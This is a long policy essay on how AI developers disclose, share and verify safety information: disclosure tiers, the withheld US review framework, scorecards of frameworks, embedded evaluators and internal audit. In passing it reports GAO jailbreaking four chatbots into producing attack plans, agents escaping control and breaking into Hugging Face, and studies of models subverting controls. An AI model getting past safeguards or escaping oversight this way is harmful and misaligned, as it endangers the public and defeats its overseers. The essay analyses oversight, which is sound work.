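- AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* is an entry in a searchable collection of AI laws and policies. It provides a summary, dates and a link to the original.
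- Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists which dangerous-capability tests each company reports, with page numbers. This can save a researcher hours.
- METR also keeps an index of its own risk assessments and its reviews of developers' reports, in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.
- Volunteers and small companies republish system cards as web pages or keep copies. Bike4Mind saved the Fable 5 card after the US government's export-control order led Anthropic to suspend access to the model, although the card itself stayed online.

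Trackers go out of date too. AGORA's entry dates Anthropic's policy to October 2024 and summarises the safety levels in force then, so someone who relied on it would miss the 2026 rewrite. METR's comparison still contains a sentence about "all three policies", apparently left over from when there were only three to compare. The trackers are run by small organisations trying to keep up with companies that revise their documents every few months.

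The public repository that companies and governments agreed to in Paris in November could make test results much easier to find and compare. It would be most useful if it kept old versions and required a common format such as STREAM's. A researcher could then take a few minutes to look up two models' virology scores and check whether the companies had used the same version of the test, information that Reed and colleagues had to piece together from three long reports.

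## What is kept from the public, and why?

Some details are missing from public documents because nobody thought to include them. Companies and governments leave out others on purpose, usually because publishing them would help an attacker, spoil a test, reveal a trade secret, create legal trouble or endanger national security. Each of these can be a good reason, but it is also easy to apply too broadly, because outsiders can't see the material they would need to challenge it.

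### Good and bad uses of the five reasons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, withheld details from attackers when it reported on its tests of AI safeguards. In spring 2026, its staff secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They got past the safeguards on all four and, in under 12 hours on each, obtained information for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the scenarios, the time taken and its finding that the plans were largely viable. It left out the prompts and the attack "recipes", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

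GAO also didn't say which model produced which plan. Readers lost little because, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

The risk of revealing hazardous information is a much weaker reason to leave every example question out of a system card, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did with their biological tests in spring 2025. In March of that year, the Frontier Model Forum had recommended that developers publish one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

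Publishing the questions in a test can also ruin it, because they may end up in a model's training data. This justifies keeping most of the questions private, but not withholding the score, the number of questions or human experts' average score, because a model can't learn the answers from those.

Commercial secrecy makes sense for the data and methods behind a model, which a rival could copy. It makes less sense for the number of hours a red team spent attacking the model, because no competitor could use that number to build a better chatbot. If Alder, the invented company from earlier examples, refused to disclose it, the company would mainly be hiding how little testing it had done.

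Companies can fairly keep voluntary reports of near misses confidential for fear of lawsuits and fines, because a company that expects a penalty for every report will stop writing them. But that fear is a poor reason to keep quiet after an agent has broken into someone else's systems, because the victims need to know so they can change their passwords and check what is missing.

National security can justify withholding a technical discovery. CNA reported that on 3 December 2026, US officials and six AI companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Publishing the details could give criminals and spies a head start, so it is reasonable to publish only the assessment. National security is a weaker reason for keeping a whole set of rules secret, as the US government has done with its framework for reviewing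 frontier models.

### One result, four audiences

A company can keep a test result to itself, or share it with other companies, with governments or with everyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from biological tests into three tiers:

- **Public disclosure** covers what anyone may read.
- **Disclosure among trusted networks** covers what a developer may share with government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers, among others.
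- **Private disclosure** covers what only the people responsible for dealing with the danger should see.

The Forum advises developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe. It worries about information hazards, where the knowledge itself could help someone do harm, and attention hazards, where a report gives a malicious person an idea.

Birch, the other invented company, tested its model on 60 novices, and its red team later found a jailbreak that beat both of its main safeguards. Under the Forum's tiers, Birch might describe this work as follows:

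| Audience | What Birch would disclose |
|---|---|
| Its own safety staff | Everything, including the exact jailbreak, the private test data and the training data |
| Other developers | The full threat model, the detailed methods and analysis, and the fact that a weakness exists, without naming the model or the trick |
| Government agencies | The same as other developers, plus the jailbreak if an agency needs it to guard against the danger |
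| The public | The purpose and outline of the study, who took part, that 10 of 30 novices succeeded with the model and 6 of 30 without it, and why so small a study can't settle the question |

The public version gives a fair amount of information, and a reader could use it to form their own view. Birch could also share the jailbreak more widely after fixing the problem, or after a set period, for which the Forum suggests 12 months as an example.

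The tiers depend partly on the results. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall level of risk. Some experts wanted extra openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. Both ideas are sensible, but together they mean the public learns least about the most dangerous models. A reader also can't tell whether a report is short because the results were alarming or because the testing was poor.

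Disagreement among the experts also led to less disclosure. Many of them thought developers should publish how they drew out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools or extra training. The Forum found too little consensus for that and put the details in the middle tier. It suggested that developers could still publish the hours they spent or the general techniques they used. Developers should do so, because a low score is weak evidence of a model's limits if the testers made little effort.

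The Forum is also cautious with its own projects. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, researchers it helped fund had written about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons but were waiting for a hazard review before releasing the prompts.

### What rival companies tell each other

If Birch finds a trick that gets past its safeguards, the same trick may work on Alder's model. Birch could warn Alder, but Alder might use the information to improve its own products, and the companies' lawyers might worry about antitrust law.

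The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to make such warnings easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they can exchange:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who might be responsible and how they operate
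- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, advanced hacking or acting autonomously

Sharing is voluntary. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes, all connected with safety or security. For example, a member could train its model to resist a jailbreak that another member shared, or add the jailbreak to its tests, but it couldn't use the information to build a better coding assistant. That limit may be hard to enforce, because a company can't easily forget what it has learned about a rival's model when it designs its next product.

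The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security weaknesses. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members, and to create tools for the wider field that would be too sensitive to publish.

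The agreement is probably useful, but outsiders have little evidence of how useful. The Forum didn't say how many warnings members had exchanged, how quickly they had fixed the problems or which safeguards had improved. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements", but again gave no example. A yearly count of warnings and fixes would show whether members use the agreement regularly, and would give attackers almost no help.

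### Sharing is not the same as reporting

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continual, mostly voluntary exchange meant to prevent future problems. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

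The Forum recommends defining precisely what companies must report. If the definition is too broad, officials may receive so many trivial reports that they overlook the serious ones. If it is vague, companies will interpret it differently, and nobody can compare their reports. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also wants deadlines that allow for a proper investigation. It warns that an authority that receives reports won't necessarily have the staff to act on them.

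This is mostly good advice, though the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. California's definition is already narrow and may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in two months later. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would solve much of the problem with deadlines, since a company can report an agent's escape before knowing the cause.

The Forum's most important recommendation is that sharing information with another company shouldn't itself create a duty to report it to a regulator. Otherwise, a company might keep a jailbreak secret to avoid dealing with the regulator. But this protection should cover only the act of sharing. If an event already meets the legal definition of an incident, the company should have to report it whether or not it has told other companies.

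### The unreleased US review framework

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. It also gave officials 60 days to design a framework for voluntary reviews lasting up to 30 days. Developers could also ask whether the government considered a model "covered", and help choose "trusted partners" who would use the model early. The order does not describe this framework as classified.

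Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to make its AI framework public. Officials went through the framework with a group of large technology companies that day, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who confirmed that the framework "was complete by the deadline".

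A few details of the framework leaked. Sources told Axios that it exempts open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

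| Records | Length | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, and confidential government advice |
| A draft executive order, which officials cited on the legal authority for the framework | 7 pages | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the same cyber law, and confidential business information |

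The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. Officials say the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and publishing the names could also show thieves where to look for a powerful unreleased model.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework. The order had already made its purpose, main steps and 30-day limit public, so it is hard to believe that officials couldn't release a single paragraph of the seven pages. The national security exemption also applies only to classified information. Yet TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes a White House spokesperson who defended the secrecy by saying that officials wouldn't "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

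### What is a secret practice worth?

A safety practice can protect people even when it is kept secret. For example, if government testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, everyone who uses the model benefits. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive".

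Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews, or even say who took part. The public therefore can't distinguish a model that passed a demanding review from one that officials barely looked at. A company could still advertise the review, and its customers would not know what standard the model had met.

Other developers can't learn from the framework either. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Nobody can recommend the framework as best practice when most developers haven't read it. Without the text, researchers can't find its mistakes, and members of Congress can't decide which parts belong in law.

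In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) makes the stronger complaint that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so this isn't true on paper. But the government had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June, so a company might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Publishing the framework would at least show what officials ask of a company that agrees.

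### Ways to publish more

Summaries work well for trade secrets and national security, because a writer can explain a decision without revealing the sensitive details behind it. But the organisation withholding those details usually writes the summary. METR, for example, found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated.

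Delayed publication is better suited to jailbreaks, legal investigations and tests that developers have stopped using, since the reason for secrecy eventually disappears. GAO's report was dated 16 October, but the public didn't see it until 18 November. Delay does little to reduce the danger of instructions for making a pathogen, which will be just as dangerous in a year. Companies should set the release date in advance, because a temporary delay can easily become permanent.

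A company or government can also publish its methods without the results. This reduces legal exposure, because a bad result is more useful to an opponent in court than a description of the test. It also helps when officials don't want foreign governments to know what a model can do. The US government could explain how it reviews models without saying how any of them performed, and outsiders could then judge whether the process was demanding. When the method itself is dangerous, as with GAO's prompts, it is better to publish only the results.

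The most complete remedy for this secrecy is to let outsiders see everything and publish their judgement. They can examine private test questions and jailbreaks without making either public, and sign agreements to protect trade secrets. With security clearance, they can also read classified material. Outside review helps least when a company withholds information for legal reasons, because a critical judgement can also be used in court. Its value also depends on how much the outsiders see and whether the company can stop them from publishing.

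Officials could combine several of these remedies for the US framework by publishing the seven pages without any classified thresholds, keeping the partners' names private, and letting GAO check whether the reviews follow the rules. In a 9 September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 groups from the left and right asked for something close to the first step. They wanted the framework's standards, requirements and structure made public, but accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential.

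## Do companies do what their documents say?

Suppose Alder, one of the invented companies from earlier, promises to test every new model for biological risk and publish the results. To check whether Alder keeps its promise, an outsider needs the promise to be specific enough that a breach would be clear, evidence that the tests took place, and access to the records behind that evidence. Most developers word their promises too loosely for such a check and publish patchy evidence. Outsiders only began to get deep access in 2026.

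### Are the promises specific enough to break?

The most thorough study of the frameworks' wording comes from SaferAI. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if the researchers can't imagine a better answer. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

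Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Area | Median | Best company | Best passages from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
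| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

For the last column, the researchers took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined those scores using the usual weights. In an example with two equally weighted criteria, Alder scores 80% and 20%, an average of 50%, and Birch, the other invented company, scores 10% and 60%, an average of 35%. A company that copied the better passage for each criterion would score 80% and 60%, an average of 70%. The real figure of 54% is therefore what a developer could score by copying its competitors' best passages.

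A framework combining the best passages from existing ones would score three times the median, which makes it hard to argue that better frameworks are impossible. This argument is stronger for governance than for risk analysis. Companies could copy many good governance practices from each other but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the best passages combined score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. A regulator could reasonably demand better governance now, but might have to wait for better risk analysis.

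Companies other than the leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for example, has a formal risk committee and promises yearly external audits. The leading developers could learn from such commitments, but ambitious promises are easier to make when nobody expects a company's models to be dangerous. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

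Some of the lowest scores were for efforts to find new kinds of risk, where nine companies scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so any of them can always say that its safeguards are good enough.

#### Promises that became vaguer

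Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the versions:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils with a role in oversight | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research | Compares the pace with "historical rates" |
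| Google DeepMind | Said red-teaming and new threat models would lead to updates of its safety cases | Says it may update them if monitoring suggests a need |
| xAI | Committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards | Says it may show outside red teams unredacted publications |
| xAI | Promised to notify law enforcement immediately | Says it may notify law enforcement |

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. xAI could fairly argue that the draft was never binding, and it may have had reasons unrelated to Grok 4 for removing the thresholds, but it didn't explain the change.

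Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework also removed an important commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Stelling and colleagues treat the change as a better example of how to revise a framework, because Anthropic published its reasoning at length. This let readers assess the reasoning, and many disagreed with it.

#### How much weight the scores can bear

The researchers acknowledge that they checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get credit for a threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for hiring an unqualified auditor. Whether to give 25% or 50% is also a matter of judgement, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little.

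The ranking is also out of date. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company has since published at least *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The current policy lacks the earlier promise to pause, which earned half marks, but includes a section on how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get, so its score could now be higher or lower. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, so the top two companies both need to be scored again.

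### What evidence have companies given?

Some promises are easy to check online, and some companies have clearly broken them. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that still hadn't done so when they wrote: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

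Most promises are harder to check than that. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check all eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

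The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies scored an average of 17% on the security of model weights. The three indicators were whether a company described its security practices for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

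The 17% figure mostly measures a lack of public disclosure, so it does not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security can help a thief. Some of the companies also did little model development, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. Still, a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works, and Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could disclose more without harming themselves.

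The evidence ends in December 2024, so the scores don't measure how any company behaves today. The researchers may also have missed documents that companies had taken down or made hard to find. The scores don't measure whether the pledge made any difference, since a company that already red-teamed its models in 2023 would get the points anyway.

Nobody was responsible for checking the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues' most useful suggestion for future pledges is that companies report what they have done on each commitment about six months after making it. Reporting would take little effort, and it would have answered many of the questions that the researchers spent months on. The September 2026 accord requires outside auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

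#### Scorecards that disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades. The summer 2025 edition covered seven companies. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

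That edition used 33 indicators in six domains and covered much more than frameworks, which partly explains why its ranking differs from SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind hedged more. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind ahead, as did another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

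Stelling and colleagues say that these results complement each other, since the other scorecards also count things like safety research and model cards. That is fair, but it lets a company quote whichever ranking it likes best and leaves low grades open to dispute. Google DeepMind could reasonably ask why its research isn't counted, and Meta could ask why good research should make up for a vague framework. For most readers, the answers on individual indicators are more useful than the grades, because they can be right or wrong.

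### How much can outside evaluators see?

All of these scores depend on what companies choose to publish. To learn more, outsiders need access to the companies' internal work. In an August 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum treats third-party assessments as a way to confirm and supplement a company's internal work, not to replace it. Under that approach, the company decides whom to invite and what to show them.

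According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redacting the report.

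The evaluators deserve credit for admitting this. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, and most evaluators probably feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to go further by embedding evaluators in their companies with access like an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' sources say that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access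 and protection from retaliation.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team of six METR employees had started work. They have desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in most cases, model architectures. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six also don't share their work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

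Anthropic compares METR's staff inside the company to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. METR is in the top tier, with the widest access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. It makes some sense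 to limit an unfamiliar evaluator's access at first, but SecureBio has already published a review of the previous report, so Anthropic should be able to move it to a higher tier soon.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls.
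- METR is carrying out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, and concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review whether OpenAI's alignment tests pick up behaviour such as deception and cheating.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although it will also publish.

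The terms for Apollo are the best documented, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
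| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can criticise redactions publicly | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

The clearest strength of Apollo's assessment is its choice of claims to examine. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single good counterexample would prove that claim false, which makes it easier to test than most statements in any company's framework.

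The programme's main weakness is the assessors' limited access to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. They also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx and others are right that, on these terms, the programme falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

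Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports. But an employee's warning is most valuable when the company would rather not confirm it, and a reader who learns only of the refusal won't know what the warning was about.

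OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the work as a step towards embedded evaluation, which seems accurate.

The two programmes also differ in purpose. When Anthropic first described embedded evaluators in September, it said they could verify whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. The tasks OpenAI has announced cover its models, tests and safeguards. They are worth doing, but none involves checking whether OpenAI has followed its own Preparedness Framework.

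#### Who pays the evaluators?

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the companies give it free access to their models. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but it isn't trivial, because METR needs the models for much of its work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

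Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

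Anthropic rightly says that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company whose models it evaluates. But it also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms that are new to evaluating its models, which presumably includes Faculty at first. An evaluator that takes the company's money and needs its permission to publish isn't very independent, however good its staff are. Public companies pay their auditors too, but laws and professional bodies set auditors' duties and can punish neglect, and AI evaluators don't yet have any similar oversight.

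Developers could solve most of this by paying into a common fund that someone else distributes. The companies' planned standards body could run the fund if its board were independent.

#### What redactions do to a report

Redactions vary a lot between reports. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the four companies it examined had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

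Anthropic redacted METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much more heavily. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that explaining what was driving the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster.

That is a serious argument, because the report was about what makes AI research faster. But McCandlish acknowledged that the same details are commercially valuable, which makes the argument convenient too. An outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more for any particular line.

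METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much was withheld. Every outside assessment should include a table like this, which would be a very small burden on the company.

#### What the checks have found

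METR has checked one of Anthropic's main safety claims against private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic had a threshold, published a report on it and gave its reasons, so it would have done well on most scorecards of company documents. It took someone with access to internal data to say that the company might have crossed that threshold.

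The review came out in November, though, almost four months after the date it describes. A review that late can correct the record but can't affect decisions the company made in the meantime. Evaluators who work inside the company all year should be quicker, which is probably the best argument for embedding them.

### The case for internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's staff follow its rules and whether those rules work. The team is part of the company but independent of the managers it examines, and it usually reports to the board. Banks and other large companies have had such teams for decades.

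An internal auditor can see what outsiders can't, including customer data, legal files, model architecture and staff messages. The board can read the auditor's report unredacted, and the auditor can review a safety decision before a model's release instead of months afterwards. At OpenAI, some staff knew in May 2026 that agents had reached the internet, but the news didn't get to the people who needed it. Audit teams routinely follow up unresolved issues like this.

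Few companies mention internal audit in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for it, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for saying that its independent internal audit covers its framework, although it didn't make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only the paperwork.

Suppose an auditor visits Alder after its simulation with 60 novices. An auditor who checks only compliance will confirm that the simulation took place on time and that the right person signed the form. One who checks whether the control works will ask why Alder used 60 people when it needed about 280. The second kind of audit requires someone who understands the science, and such people are scarce and expensive. Outside audits can also be limited to compliance. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic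 promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

Internal auditors can't replace outside evaluators, because they are employees who may own shares in the company or want to be promoted, and the public rarely sees their reports. But they could greatly reduce the work of outside evaluation. An outsider who trusts the audit team's records can check a sample of them instead of starting from nothing, then publish an opinion on whether the team is competent and whether managers listen to it. The signatories of the White House accord have to set up internal teams by the end of December 2026, so their first outside auditors could start by reviewing those teams.

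### What the companies say in reply

Companies have two good answers to the people who score their documents. The first is that they need flexibility, because nobody knows yet which tests and safeguards will work best. A company that committed to a particular test in 2024 might now be wasting time on one that every model passes. The second, from the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep weaker safeguards.

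This is a good reason to be vague about the science, but companies are often vague about things that don't depend on it. Google DeepMind, for example, stopped naming the councils that oversee its safety decisions. A company can say who decides, how soon it will publish its results and who may see the evidence, even if it can't say what score would indicate danger.

Companies may also do more than they write down. Stelling and colleagues accept this, and some evidence supports it. All twelve frameworks scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, but ten months later Anthropic gave METR terms that came fairly close to that.

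But a company can also do worse than its documents suggest, so a good framework isn't evidence that the company is safe. OpenAI came first in the study by Wang and colleagues and second in SaferAI's, and it later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This doesn't prove that the scores are worthless, because a company with lower scores might have had just as many incidents and noticed fewer of them.

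Stelling and colleagues add that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with impressive documents. This hurts the careful company, which gets no credit for its work. It could fix that fairly easily by letting an evaluator compare its practice with its framework and publish the differences.
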